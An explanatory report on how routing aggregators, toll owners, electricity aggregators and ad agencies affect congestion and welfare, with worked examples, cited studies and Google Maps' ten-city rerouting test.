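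The proof for affine delays starts from equal companies and gradually changes their sizes:

1. Give each of the K companies the same amount of traffic. Total delay is then no higher than with individual users, as the potential function for equal companies shows.
2. Shrink one company to the size of the smallest real one, and divide the traffic it gives up equally among the others. Then shrink a second company to the size of the next smallest, dividing its surplus among those not yet adjusted, and continue until every company has its real size.
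3. Each transfer moves traffic from a smaller company to larger ones. On a series-parallel network, a larger company has more traffic than a smaller one on every road that either of them uses. With affine delays, this implies that the companies already adjusted do not reroute at all when the others change size.
4. Adding traffic to one of the larger companies therefore raises total delay by no more than removing it from the shrinking company lowers it. Total delay never rises along the way, so it ends no higher than with individual users.

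Bhaskar and colleagues extend the result to other convex delays by showing that affine delays are the worst case. One way to see why is to replace each delay function with its tangent at the companies' equilibrium. The companies' marginal costs stay the same, so their traffic and total delay do too. The tangents lie on or below the original functions, and on a series-parallel network lower delay functions cannot slow individual users down. The replacement therefore cannot improve the companies' total delay relative to that of individual users.

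This reduces the worst-case losses from competition. With the degree-four delay functions that planners use, the limit on the price of anarchy falls from 11.09 on general networks to 2.15, which is also the limit for individual users. Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that on series-parallel networks the price of anarchy is at most the number of companies, which Harks had shown for parallel roads. With two companies, the delay is therefore at most twice the optimum, however steep the delay functions are.

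City streets rarely meet the condition. A single cross street that lets drivers switch routes halfway breaks the series-parallel pattern, and most cities also have many origins and destinations.

### A merger that hurts its own customers

Catoni and Pallottino (1991), in *Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes*, gave numerical examples in which total cost does not fall as the number of non-cooperating players falls. They were interested in route guidance systems, then a new way to reroute vehicles and reduce congestion. Cominetti and colleagues built on this work and showed that players who join forces can themselves end up worse off.

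Their example with a total delay of 3.89 can also describe a merger between two existing companies. Two groups of one unit each can use a shared road or an alternative. The alternative takes 1.9 for the first group, who are individual users, and 2.8 for the second. Suppose two companies each control half of the second group.

| | Delay of the companies' customers | Delay of the individual users | Total delay |
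|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 1.90 | 1.90 | 3.80 |
| The two companies merge | 1.99 | 1.90 | 3.89 |
| The merged company also takes over the individual users | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.90 |

Before the merger, the shared road takes 1.9. Each company has half a unit of traffic there, so its marginal cost is 1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4, and it has no reason to use the route that takes 2.8. The merged company has a full unit there, so its marginal cost is 1.9 + 1 = 2.9. Like the single fleet in the earlier example, it diverts some vehicles to the other route, and individual users take their place on the shared road.

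The harm comes from individual users who have a better alternative than the companies do and who return to the shared road as soon as it clears. It does not come from combining different customers, since the two companies serve identical trips. The last row shows that consolidation can increase delay before reducing it. If the merged company also controlled the individual users, it would keep them off the shared road and reach the optimum.

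The earlier example of two companies with 2 and 3 units of traffic follows the same pattern. If they merged, total delay would fall from about 10.5 to 10, the same total that individual users reach.

### When mergers between existing companies help

*Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (Huang, 2013) compares total delay before and after companies merge. A merger never raises total delay if the network is "well-designed" and all delays are affine, but it can if either condition fails.

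In a well-designed network, a planner who routes traffic optimally never needs to take traffic off any road when total traffic increases. All series-parallel networks have this property, but the Braess network, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, does not. It has two routes from start to finish. The first begins with a road that takes time x, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and ends with a road that always takes time 1. The second has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. A shortcut that takes no time leads from the middle of the first route to the middle of the second, so drivers can use both of the roads that take x and avoid both that take 1.

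With half a unit of traffic, the best plan sends everyone over the shortcut. With three quarters of a unit, it sends only a quarter of a unit that way, and with a full unit it sends none, because the roads at either end of the shortcut are too crowded. The best amount of traffic on the shortcut falls as total traffic grows, so the network is not well-designed.

If one company in this network has 0.7 units of traffic and the other has 0.3, the larger one avoids the shortcut while the smaller one sends all its traffic over it. The series-parallel proof relies on a larger company having more traffic on every road, so it can't be used here to predict how rivals will respond when companies change size.

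A merger can reduce total delay even when the test fails. In this example, merging two equal companies that share one unit of traffic reduces total delay from 1.56 to 1.50. But Huang found a single-origin network, with companies of 200, 20.9 and 0.1 units, where merging the two smaller ones raises total delay. Wan (2015) reports this result in reverse in *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games*, but the example can serve as the counterexample Wan intends only if merging raises delay.

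The standard delay functions planners use for real roads are not affine, so Huang's guarantee does not cover an ordinary merger between two navigation services, even on a well-designed network.

### Which companies want to merge

A merger that reduces total delay may still hurt the companies that merge. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each control a third of the traffic on Pigou's roads. The last row of the table divides the merged company's delay in proportion to traffic.

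| | Traffic on the narrow road | Delay of A and B together | Delay of C | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.750 | 0.542 | 0.271 | 0.813 |
| A and B merge | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| All three merge | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

When A and B merge, they reduce their combined traffic on the narrow road from a half to a third of a unit. C responds by moving all its traffic there. The merger lowers total delay by 4 per cent, but C's delay falls by more than the total. A and B's delay rises, so they would not merge if delay were their only concern.

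Wan (2012) showed that groups of drivers on parallel roads benefit everyone compared with the case where all drivers choose alone, so the result gives two existing companies no reason to merge. Wan also showed that when members leave a group and choose for themselves, the delay of all drivers who choose alone rises or stays the same, so drivers outside the group have reason to want its members to stay.

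Each of the three companies would do better in a full merger than if all stayed separate, but C would do better still if only A and B merged. Whether the full merger lasts depends on what a company expects the other two to do if it leaves. Its delay falls from 0.250 to 0.222 if they stay together, but rises to 0.271 if they separate as well.

Sultana and Kavitha (2024), in *Cooperate or Compete*, study this type of problem under the cautious assumption that a group breaks away only if it would gain no matter how the others regroup. Under this assumption, the full merger on Pigou's roads is stable. In their own model, each player instead sends one job at a time down a single link, and the reward from a link falls as more players use it. Groups can share their rewards in any proportion, but each member after the first adds a fixed coordination cost.

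One group containing everyone is stable in this model if one link is far better than the rest and coordination is cheap. Players outside such a group would all compete for the good link, whereas the group can use every link and share the proceeds. If several links are similarly good, the outcome depends on how many there are:

- With fewer worthwhile links than players and cheap coordination, no arrangement is stable. Players may keep changing partners in search of a better deal. Higher coordination costs can make some arrangements stable, though not the group of everyone.
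- With enough links of moderate value, every arrangement is stable when coordination costs little. At higher costs, the stable arrangements have one group of several players and leave the others on their own.

When coordination is difficult enough, staying separate is always stable. The model shows that a single provider may fail to emerge or last, even where it would produce the best total outcome. However, it does not directly predict mergers between fleets, which can divide their traffic over many routes.

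### Why a company might divide itself

If merging can hurt the companies involved, a company can gain by splitting. Wan considers a company that divides its traffic among independent deputies, each of which minimises the delay of its own part. The company's total delay is the sum of the deputies' delays.

In Wan's example, one road takes 10 + x, another takes 1 + 10x, and two companies each have half a unit of traffic. At equilibrium, each sends 0.318 units down the second road, which takes 7.36, and the rest down the first, which takes 10.36. Now company 1 divides itself into two equal deputies:

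1. If nobody has rerouted yet, each deputy has only 0.159 units on the quicker road. Its own marginal cost is 8.95 there and 10.45 on the slower road, so it moves traffic to the quicker one.
2. The quicker road fills up, and company 2 moves some of its vehicles to the slower road to protect the rest.
3. At the new equilibrium, company 1's deputies have 0.455 units on the quicker road, while company 2 has 0.25.

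| | Delay of company 1 | Delay of company 2 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company splits | 4.227 | 4.227 | 8.455 |
| Company 1 splits in two | 4.125 | 4.585 | 8.710 |
| Both companies split in two | 4.456 | 4.456 | 8.913 |
| The companies merge | 4.125 | 4.125 | 8.250 |

Wan gives 4.14 and 8.28 for the first case, but the stated traffic pattern produces the figures in the table. The last row divides the merged company's delay equally.

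Each company gains by splitting whether or not the other does, but both are worse off if both split than if neither does. Merging would give each company the same delay as being the only one to split, without harming the other.

Wan proves that on two parallel roads, splitting a company never reduces total delay or any rival's delay. Whether the split helps the company depends on its relative size. Splitting makes no difference if the company is so small that it already puts all its traffic on the quicker road. It also makes no difference if no company is large, because individual users then offset whatever the company does. A company much larger than all its rivals loses by splitting, because it has no large rival to push onto the slower road. Companies between these extremes may gain.

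The best split gives a company the same delay as it would have if it could fix its routes first and make its rivals respond. In the example, dividing into two equal halves achieves this. Splitting helps because it commits the company to crowding the quicker road. The undivided company would like its rivals to expect this, but once they had moved away, it would want to send less traffic there. Its deputies each have less traffic to protect, so they keep crowding the road.

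On other networks, splitting can benefit the public too. In the example where a merger raised total delay from 3.80 to 3.89, the merged company could bring the delay back to 3.80 by having two independent systems each route half its vehicles, and its customers would receive the whole gain.

### What a merger review would need to know

Market shares are not enough to predict how a merger will affect delay. In the example where the merging companies' own customers lose, each company controls a quarter of all traffic before the merger. On Pigou's roads, a merger between two companies of the same size, with individual users making up the other half of traffic, would reduce total delay from 0.861 to 0.813. The reviewer would also have to know which other routes outsiders can take and whether they would fill the space that the merged company leaves.

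An authority that waits for companies to propose mergers might also never see some of the mergers that would reduce delay most. Companies A and B above, for example, would need another reason to merge, such as lower running costs or more power to raise prices, because the time savings go to C.

Ownership does not determine how many aggregators there are, either. If a merged company keeps two routing systems, each minimising only its own customers' delay, traffic will be the same as before the merger. Wan points out that rivals cannot detect a split, because they are affected only by the amount of other companies' traffic on each road. A regulator could detect one by asking what each routing system minimises and whose vehicles it counts. It would need the same information to judge a forced break-up, which cannot reduce total delay on two parallel roads but would do so in the shared-road example.

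The case for a single provider is strongest when it would control all the traffic, because it would then take all the delay into account. A dominant provider still shares the roads with outsiders, and a merger that raises its market share from half to three quarters is not generally guaranteed to reduce delay.

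## Aggregators that pursue profit or client retention instead of low total cost

A fleet that minimises its clients' total travel time takes the number of trips as given. A company that sets a price influences how many people travel, and may earn more by serving fewer of them. If its clients can leave, it may avoid a routing plan that lowers the average travel time but makes some trips slower.

### A monopolist that counts all the congestion

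Suppose one company owns the only road into a town and charges a toll. When q thousand people travel, delay costs each traveller q dollars. The traveller who most wants to go values the trip at $12, and the value falls by $1 with each further thousand people. Welfare is the total value of the trips minus the total cost of delay. Tolls cancel out because the company receives what the travellers pay.

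1. With no toll, people travel until the last one's trip is worth only the delay: 12 − q = q. Six thousand people travel.
2. At the optimum, the last trip is worth its own delay plus the delay it causes others: 12 − q = q + q. Four thousand people travel, and a toll of $4 would bring this about.
3. The company can charge what the last traveller will pay after allowing for delay, which is 12 − 2q. Its revenue, q(12 − 2q), is highest when three thousand people travel and the toll is $6.

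| | Toll | Travellers | Company's revenue | Travellers' gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | $0 | 6,000 | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Optimum | $4 | 4,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Monopoly | $6 | 3,000 | $18,000 | $4,500 | $22,500 |

The $6 toll has two parts. With three thousand people on the road, one more traveller causes $3 of delay to the others, and the company would have to lower its tolls by that much in total to keep those customers. It therefore counts all the external delay. But the next traveller is willing to pay less than the rest, so the company would have to give up another $3 in tolls from existing customers to attract them. The company treats this second $3 as a cost, although it is no loss to society because the customers keep it. As a result, a thousand people who should travel stay at home.

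Knight's road owner did not have this problem, because the free road gave every trucker the same alternative. If everyone here valued the trip at $8, the most profitable toll would be $4, and four thousand people would travel, which is the optimal number.

In this example, the monopoly is better than a free road, but the free road would be better if each extra thousand travellers added less than 50 cents, instead of $1, to each person's delay cost.

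A company that knew what each trip was worth and could charge that amount would serve all four thousand people and keep the whole $24,000. Software that sets individual prices could come closer to this than a toll booth. *Nonlinear Pricing on Private Roads with Congestion and Toll Collection Costs* (Wang, Lindsey and Yang, 2010) models simpler pricing on a private road whose customers differ in how much they want to use it. An access fee, such as a monthly pass, always raises the owner's profit, but it can raise or lower welfare compared with charging only per trip. The fee drives away occasional users and does not discourage extra trips by people who have already paid.

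A monopolist can also give too little weight to congestion if customers value their time differently. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that the revenue-maximising toll can then be above, equal to or below the efficient one. A single toll has to suit the customers closest to leaving. If they care little about delay, the monopolist cannot charge much more for quicker service, even if other customers would pay for it.

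### Why a second company can make things worse

In 1971, Noel Edelson extended Knight's example to two roads that both slow down as they fill. Suppose the roads are identical, the delay on each equals its traffic, and one unit of traffic uses them. Without tolls, the traffic splits evenly and total delay is 0.5, which is the optimum. If one road has an owner and the other stays free, the owner earns the most by charging a toll of 0.5. Only a quarter of the traffic then uses that road, and total delay rises to 0.625.

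Salant and Seegert (2015), in *Private Access Fees and Congestion*, object that putting a toll on only one road guarantees that Knight's proposal fails. If each of the identical roads had an owner, their tolls would be equal and traffic would split evenly again. But with unequal roads, the owners' tolls are generally inefficient unless there is also a free, uncongested road quick enough for some drivers to use.

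Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2005), in *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets*, explain where the loss comes from. In one of their examples, a unit of traffic chooses between route 1, where the delay is x²/3, and route 2, where it is 2x/3. In the table, each trip is assumed to be worth 1.

| | Traffic on route 1 | Total delay | Owners' revenue | Travellers' gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
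| No tolls | 0.732 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| One owner | 0.667 | 0.173 | 0.827 | 0 | 0.827 |
| Two owners | 0.580 | 0.183 | 0.540 | 0.277 | 0.817 |

A single owner reaches the optimum. With two owners, total delay is higher than if nobody charged a toll:

1. When the owner of route 1 raises its toll, some of its customers move to route 2 and slow it down.
2. The remaining customers now have a worse alternative, so fewer of them leave than if route 2 had stayed as quick as before.
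3. The owner can therefore add a second markup to the charge for external delay. The markup equals the traffic on route 1 times the slope of the delay on route 2. The owner of route 2 does the same in reverse.
4. The busier route gets the larger second markup, so too little traffic uses it.

An owner of both routes would not gain from slowing one to keep customers on the other, because it would have to lower the toll on the route it slowed.

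Travellers are still better off by 0.277 with two owners than with one, while welfare falls by only 0.010. Most of what the owners lose goes to travellers, so an authority that gives more weight to travellers than to owners could reasonably prefer competition here.

In the worst case, route 1 never has any delay and the delay on route 2 is 3x/2. Everyone should use route 1, and a single owner would arrange this by setting its toll at 1. With two owners, the toll is 1 on route 1 and 1/2 on route 2. A third of the traffic takes route 2, where the delay is 1/2, so a sixth of the possible welfare is lost. The owner of route 1 could win those customers by lowering its toll to 1/2, but its revenue would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

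Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that on any number of parallel routes, competing owners achieve at least 5/6 of the greatest possible welfare. The proof assumes that empty routes have no delay and that the owners settle on fixed tolls. The published version of *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets* gives a slightly lower minimum, 2√2 − 2 (about 0.83), when empty routes do have delay. These minimums include the value of the trips, so they are not comparable with a price of anarchy. In the worst case above, total delay is 1/6 with two owners and zero at the optimum, so their ratio would be infinite.

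If delay rises very steeply with traffic, there may be no pair of tolls that neither owner wants to change. The owners may then vary their tolls at random, and some combinations can eliminate nearly all the welfare. In the one such example that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar work out, the average loss is at most about 16 per cent.

The model gives every trip the same value, so a monopolist never serves too few people. When values differ, a second company can raise welfare. If two companies each own half the capacity of the toll road into town, instead of one owning it all, the toll falls from $6 to $4.80, the number of travellers rises from 3,000 to 3,600, and welfare rises from $22,500 to $23,760. The halves are identical, so the extra markup doesn't push too much traffic onto either one. Whether competition helps depends on how much travellers' values differ and how unequal the routes are.

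*Price and Capacity Competition* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2006) models companies that also choose how much capacity to build before they set prices. There are usually several equilibria, and in the worst of them almost all the welfare can be lost. With N companies, the best equilibrium always achieves at least 2(√N − 1)/(N − 1) of the maximum welfare, which is 83 per cent for two companies, 67 per cent for four and 48 per cent for ten. Two companies reach the best equilibrium if the one with lower building costs chooses its capacity first.

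### Withholding power to raise its price

Electricity aggregators manage rooftop solar panels, home batteries and vehicle chargers for many households, and sell the power. In many US markets, the grid operator sets a separate price at each point on the network, equal to the cost of supplying one more unit of power there, given the limits of the power lines. An aggregator can switch off some of its solar output, and the operator cannot check afterwards how much was available.

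Azizan Ruhi, Dvijotham and colleagues (2016), in *Opportunities for Price Manipulation by Aggregators in Electricity Markets*, calculate what an aggregator could earn this way. In their six-point example network, the aggregator supplies 375.20 megawatts at one point, where the price is $20 per megawatt-hour. If it withholds 0.15 megawatts, or 0.04 per cent of its output, different limits in the network start to bind and the price there rises to $25.80. Its revenue increases by 29 per cent, from $7,504 to $9,676 an hour.

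Almost all of this gain is a transfer. Replacing the missing power costs between $20 and $25.80 per megawatt-hour, so replacing 0.15 megawatts costs society less than $4 an hour. The rest comes from those who pay for electricity or receive the money left over when prices differ across the grid. Other sellers can benefit too. At another point, the price rises from $28.70 to $30.60, which earns a 250-megawatt supplier an extra $475 an hour.

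Azizan Ruhi and colleagues also simulated three standard test networks with 14, 30 and 57 points. They raised demand until some lines were full, gave the aggregator 10 megawatts at each of a growing number of randomly chosen points, and let it withhold 1 per cent at any of them. Withholding often raised its profit by more than 25 per cent, and the gain generally grew with the aggregator's size.

These calculations show what is possible, not that any company has done it. They assume the aggregator knows the whole network and the current supply and demand at every point. Finding the most profitable cut is very hard on a general network, but Azizan Ruhi and colleagues give an efficient method for the tree-shaped networks typical of local distribution. It took ten seconds on a nine-point example.

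A larger share leads a fleet to route its vehicles better, but it gives a seller a stronger reason to withhold output. When a fleet with x_a^k vehicles on a road adds one more, it takes into account the extra delay to its own vehicles, x_a^k c_a'. When a seller with y units of output adds one more and the price falls by d, it takes into account a loss of y·d on what it already sells. Both amounts grow with the company's share. The delay is a real loss to society, but the seller's loss from the lower price is a gain to buyers.

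### One agency bidding for many advertisers

Websites and search engines sell advertising slots in automated auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two advertisers value a slot at $10 and $8, and an outsider bids $3. If the two bid separately, the first wins and pays $8. If one agency bids for both and enters only the $10 bid, the same advertiser wins and pays $3. The agency's clients gain $5 and the seller loses $5, but society loses nothing, because the slot still goes to the advertiser who values it most.

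*The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (2022) states that agencies often have to bid for several competing advertisers in the same auction, and it gives a polynomial-time method for computing coordinated bids in one version of the problem. There is some evidence that agencies do coordinate bids. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) cites a finding by Decarolis and Rovigatti that keyword costs were lower after agencies merged, if the agencies represented competing bidders. A lower price does not by itself show that social welfare fell.

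Advertisers increasingly leave bidding to software designed to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the slots are worth. Earlier models of coordination, including one by Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, assumed that bidders maximise value minus payment. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a group of bidders with the software's objective in a long series of second-price auctions. In each auction, only the group member with the highest value bids.

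They prove that for a broad class of bidding algorithms, the group wins at least as much total value in the long run this way as when its members bid separately. Each member's value minus payments also rises if the members are strong enough relative to outsiders, as they always are in a large enough group. The second result assumes that the members' values come from the same distribution.

In one simulation of 4,000 auctions, four members and an outside bidder each drew random numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows averages per auction, with payments calculated as the value won minus the reported net gain.

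| | Members bid separately | Members coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of slots the group won | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| Group's payments | 0.851 | 0.498 |
| Value minus payments | −0.077 | 0.302 |

The group gains 0.379 per auction, of which 0.353 comes from lower payments, which fall by more than 40 per cent. The seller does not recover the money from outsiders, because the group now wins almost every slot. The highest value among the four members averages 0.8, and the group wins slots worth 0.800 on average, so it has hardly lost any.

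The small rise in the value won may not be a gain to society either. When the members bid separately, each bids at least its own value, so the outsider wins only with a bid above all of their values. If that bid reflects what the slot is worth to the outsider, coordination moves slots from the outsider to a member who values them less. In that case, the best possible average in this simulation is 0.833, the expected highest of five draws, and the coordinated group reaches only about 0.80.

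Two other effects could offset this loss. Coordination stops a member from losing a slot to another member who values it less but bids more aggressively. And if the outside bid is the seller's minimum price, winning more often fills slots that would have stayed empty. Guan and colleagues do not report total welfare, so the overall effect is unclear.

The results were different when Guan and colleagues drew the bidders' values from 2.5 million records of real winning prices. With four members in the group, coordination raised the value won per auction from 0.620 to 0.928. The group's payments also rose, from 0.660 to 0.773, so the advertisers gained by winning more rather than by paying less.

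### Clients who get the slower route

An aggregator that does not charge per trip may still need to keep its clients, for example because it earns money from advertising. Suppose it controls all the traffic on roads A and B in the first section's example, where every trip takes 2.33 if drivers choose their own routes. At the system optimum, half the clients take A in 2.00 and half take B in 2.50, for an average of 2.25. A client on B can see that A would be half a time unit quicker.

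To keep such clients, the aggregator could promise a cap on how much slower any route will be than the quickest one. The tighter the cap, the more traffic the aggregator has to leave on A.

| Largest detour allowed | Traffic on A | Average time | Share of the possible saving achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 2.333 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.633 | 2.303 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.583 | 2.271 | 75% |
| 0.40 | 0.533 | 2.253 | 96% |
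| 0.50 | 0.500 | 2.250 | 100% |

A cap that halves the largest detour reduces the saving by only a quarter. The last vehicles the aggregator moves to B are the ones whose move helps everyone else least, so a loose cap reduces the saving only slightly.

If the aggregator instead promises that no trip will take longer than it would without the aggregator, no improvement is possible on these roads. B already takes 2.33 when everyone chooses their own route, and each extra vehicle makes it slower. On Pigou's roads, the aggregator can keep this promise and still reach the optimum, because the optimum leaves nobody worse off.

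Battifarano and Qian argue that people who make many trips should care about their average time. A client who takes A on half of their trips and B on the other half averages 2.25, which is better than 2.33. This works only if the aggregator shares the slow trips among its clients. If it always sends the same commuter down B, each of that person's trips takes 2.50.

Random assignment shares them out imperfectly. A client who makes five trips has a 19 per cent chance of getting B at least four times, and so of averaging more than 2.33. Over 20 trips, the chance of doing worse than without the aggregator is about 6 per cent. Strict alternation removes this risk but requires the aggregator to track each client's past trips.

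Even under a fair rotation, clients are tempted to leave, because a client who leaves while everyone else stays can take A every day, with a travel time of 2.00. Suppose the aggregator keeps minimising its remaining clients' total travel time as others leave.

| Share of traffic that stays | Average time per client | Time per driver who left | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 | 2.00 for the first to leave | 2.25 |
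| 75% | 2.31 | 2.17 | 2.27 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

An individual client benefits from leaving until half the clients have left, and by then the aggregator no longer reduces anyone's travel time. The averaging argument shows that clients are better off than if the service did not exist, but not that any one of them should stay.

Clients may stay for other benefits of the service. Battifarano and Qian point out that ride-hailing passengers can do other things while traveling, and that drivers with a navigation app do not have to remember directions. In this example, the first client would stay only if such benefits were worth at least 0.25 time units per trip. The company could also pass on some of the savings as lower fares or subscription discounts.

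Clients may also not know that a quicker route exists. Battifarano and Qian note that users can hardly check whether a suggested route is the best one, and that many people choose fuel-saving routes in Google Maps even though the app labels them as slower. An aggregator that relies on clients not noticing could lose them to a competitor that shows each driver the quickest route. If the aggregator did the same to keep its clients, traffic would return to the user equilibrium.

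## What navigation services and automated vehicles do to traffic

For six months, Google Maps steered some drivers in ten large US cities away from congested roads to test whether this would speed up traffic overall, and it did slightly. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe the test as the first large real-world study of its kind. The full paper, *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, was published in *Nature Cities*.

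### Google's test in ten cities

Navigation software gives every road segment a weight, mainly the time it takes to drive, and looks for the route with the lowest total. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested segments and raised their weights in the software. The software then avoided these segments if another route took a similar time on similar types of road. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2 per cent of trips.

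The researchers alternated between altered and normal routing each day across the whole city. If they had rerouted randomly chosen drivers instead, the other drivers would also have benefited from the emptier roads, so comparing the two groups would have missed much of the effect.

| Where and when | What changed | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen segments | Speed | about +2% |
| Chosen segments | Rate of fuel consumption | −0.5% to −1.0% |
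| All affected segments | Speed | about +0.35% |
| All affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | Speed | about +0.5% |

The last two rows better show the net effect because they include the roads that received the diverted traffic. In Atlanta, cars moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which gained only a little traffic. Drivers who did not use Google Maps also benefited, since they share the same roads.

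These gains are small. A 0.35 per cent speed increase saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, reports a 0.7 per cent reduction in travel time for cars in the congested areas. But some cities may not have much more to gain. In the earlier simulation of Pittsburgh, even the system optimum cut total delay by only 1.2 per cent.

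Earlier forecasts were far more optimistic. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated a central router that gave varying weight to the social good, and found that a moderate weight was enough for significant savings. The Register (2016) reported that such routing could cut congestion by up to 30 per cent. Part of the difference is that the percentages measure different things. If congestion makes up a fifth of a trip's duration, cutting it by 30 per cent shortens the trip by 6 per cent. The simulated router could also send drivers on less convenient routes, whereas Google offered only alternatives that took about as long.

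### Whether Google's clients gave anything up

A navigation service normally tries to find the best route for each client separately. On test days, Google Maps in effect minimised each client's travel time plus an artificial penalty for using the road segments chosen for the test. The penalty was a rough substitute for the delay a driver causes others, which tends to be largest on busy roads.

Such diversions can delay clients very little. In Pigou's two-road example, moving the first 2 per cent of drivers to the wide road cuts total delay by almost 2 per cent without lengthening those drivers' trips.

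Google's clients as a group probably gained too, since few of them had to change route and many drove on faster roads. A company that cared only about its own clients' total travel time would have had reason to make many of the same diversions. The test does not show whether Google would send clients down clearly slower routes to help outsiders, as a fleet that minimised everyone's total delay did in the Sioux Falls calculations.

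### What could change if the routing were permanent

Because the routing alternated from day to day, the test is good evidence that the altered recommendations caused the faster traffic. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if Google made the change permanent. Commuters who choose routes from experience had little chance to learn that a highway had become quicker, because it was quicker only on some days. If the rerouting were permanent, some of them might return to the highway and fill the freed space, as individual users do in the models of a single fleet. Other people might start making trips they had previously avoided.

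Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* that an experiment by a navigation provider does not observe the movements of non-users. Google can infer that non-users benefited from the higher speeds on shared roads, but it cannot follow their whole trips. The fuel figures are rates, so they may also miss the extra fuel that diverted drivers burn by going farther.

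### Giving each driver the quickest route

Researchers have long worried about normal navigation services, which route each user separately. Planetizen (2018) described a University of California, Berkeley study that found that in some scenarios apps could help individual drivers while making overall congestion worse. Alexandre Bayen, who directed the institute behind that study, later worked on Google's test.

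Better information can increase total delay even if it is completely accurate. Take the two roads from the section on single fleets, where road 1 takes x and road 2 takes 0.5 + x. Suppose drivers with imperfect knowledge put 65 per cent of the traffic on road 1. Road 1 then takes 0.65 and road 2 takes 0.85. The drivers on road 2 are mistakenly taking the slower road, which shortens the trip for everyone on road 1. Total delay is 0.72, very close to the optimum of 0.719. If an app shows everyone the quickest route, drivers move to road 1 until both roads take 0.75, and total delay rises to 0.75.

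Other mistakes by uninformed drivers increase delay. If these drivers put only 40 per cent of the traffic on road 1, total delay is 0.82, and the same app reduces it to 0.75. The effect of navigation on a city therefore depends on which routes people would have taken without it.

*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Google's first large estimate, used a simulation of Salt Lake City to compare drivers' usual routes with real-time navigation. Users saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their carbon dioxide emissions on average. Among users for whom the app found a different route, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 per cent. These figures cover only the app's users, so they do not show whether total delay fell. They also reflect traffic during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected greater savings as congestion returned.

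Cornacchia and colleagues tested heavier traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from vehicle GPS records and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom's service. They then simulated the morning peak, varying the share of drivers who followed a service from none to all. To represent the remaining drivers' imperfect knowledge, the simulator randomly inflated the travel time of each road, and these drivers took the route that then looked quickest.

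| | Fall in number of road segments used, if everyone follows a service | Carbon dioxide per vehicle in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | Lowest when 70–80% follow a service |
| Milan | 4–7% | Google and TomTom: 19–22% lower if everyone follows; Bing and Mapbox: lowest at 60–70% |
| Rome | 10–14% | Lowest at 20–70%, depending on the service; at high adoption, four of the six raise emissions |

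In Rome, the increase over having no navigation reached 9.1 per cent with Bing and 2.2 per cent with Google Maps. Google Maps therefore produced the expected larger savings in heavier traffic in Milan but not in Rome. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where the services send people. In Florence, the services shifted traffic to a main road that had been only moderately busy, whereas in Rome they added it to roads that were already full.

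In all three cities, traffic moved towards highways and major arterial roads. These make up about 6 per cent of the network, but their share of emissions in Florence rose from 18 to 36 per cent as adoption went from 0 to 100 per cent. Google's field test instead moved traffic from a few crowded roads to many quieter ones.

The concentration of traffic on fewer roads does not by itself explain why the benefits fade. Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the simulation on an artificial grid of identical roads. When all the traffic had the same origin and destination, drivers used fewer roads as adoption grew, yet emissions kept falling. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle of the grid, the quickest routes met at the same junctions, and emissions stopped improving.

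A mixture of competing services produced much the same results as a single one, and their recommended routes overlapped by 76 per cent on average. In the routing games with several aggregators, the number of companies matters because each takes into account the delay to its own clients, but Cornacchia and colleagues assume that none of these services does so. TomTom's eco-routing, which balances each driver's time against fuel, followed the same pattern because it also ignores the effect on other drivers.

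One important limitation of the simulation is that a jam caused by the services' recommendations did not change later recommendations. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic. A service with live data would send some drivers around the jam, which could weaken the concentration. Cornacchia and colleagues expect repeated feedback between drivers and services to strengthen it instead, but their experiment cannot determine which would happen.

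*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) also finds that partial adoption works best. It models congestion as an infection that spreads between roads, and traffic in the model performs best when 30 to 60 per cent of users follow dynamic routing. At 40 per cent, congestion clears fastest relative to how fast it spreads. The best share varies too much between models and cities to serve as a general target. In both studies, though, a service that helps each client can become less useful to the public as more people follow it.

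### When advice makes traffic swing back and forth

Advice based on live data can cause a different problem if many drivers act on it before the data is updated. Suppose one unit of traffic is split evenly between two identical roads, and the travel time on each road equals the amount of traffic on it, x. Total delay is 0.5, the lowest possible. Now suppose a fraction r of the drivers start using an app that recommends whichever road was quicker at the last update, while the others stay evenly split.

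1. After an update, all the app's users take the same road. It carries (1 + r)/2, and the other carries (1 − r)/2.
2. At the next update, the second road looks quicker, so all the app's users switch to it.
3. The two roads keep changing places, and total delay stays at (1 + r²)/2.

Total delay is 1 per cent above the optimum when a tenth of drivers use the app, 25 per cent above when half do, and double the optimum when all do. The app's users are always on the slower road. When half of drivers use the app, their trips take 0.75 while other drivers' trips average 0.5, so a user would do better to ignore the app.

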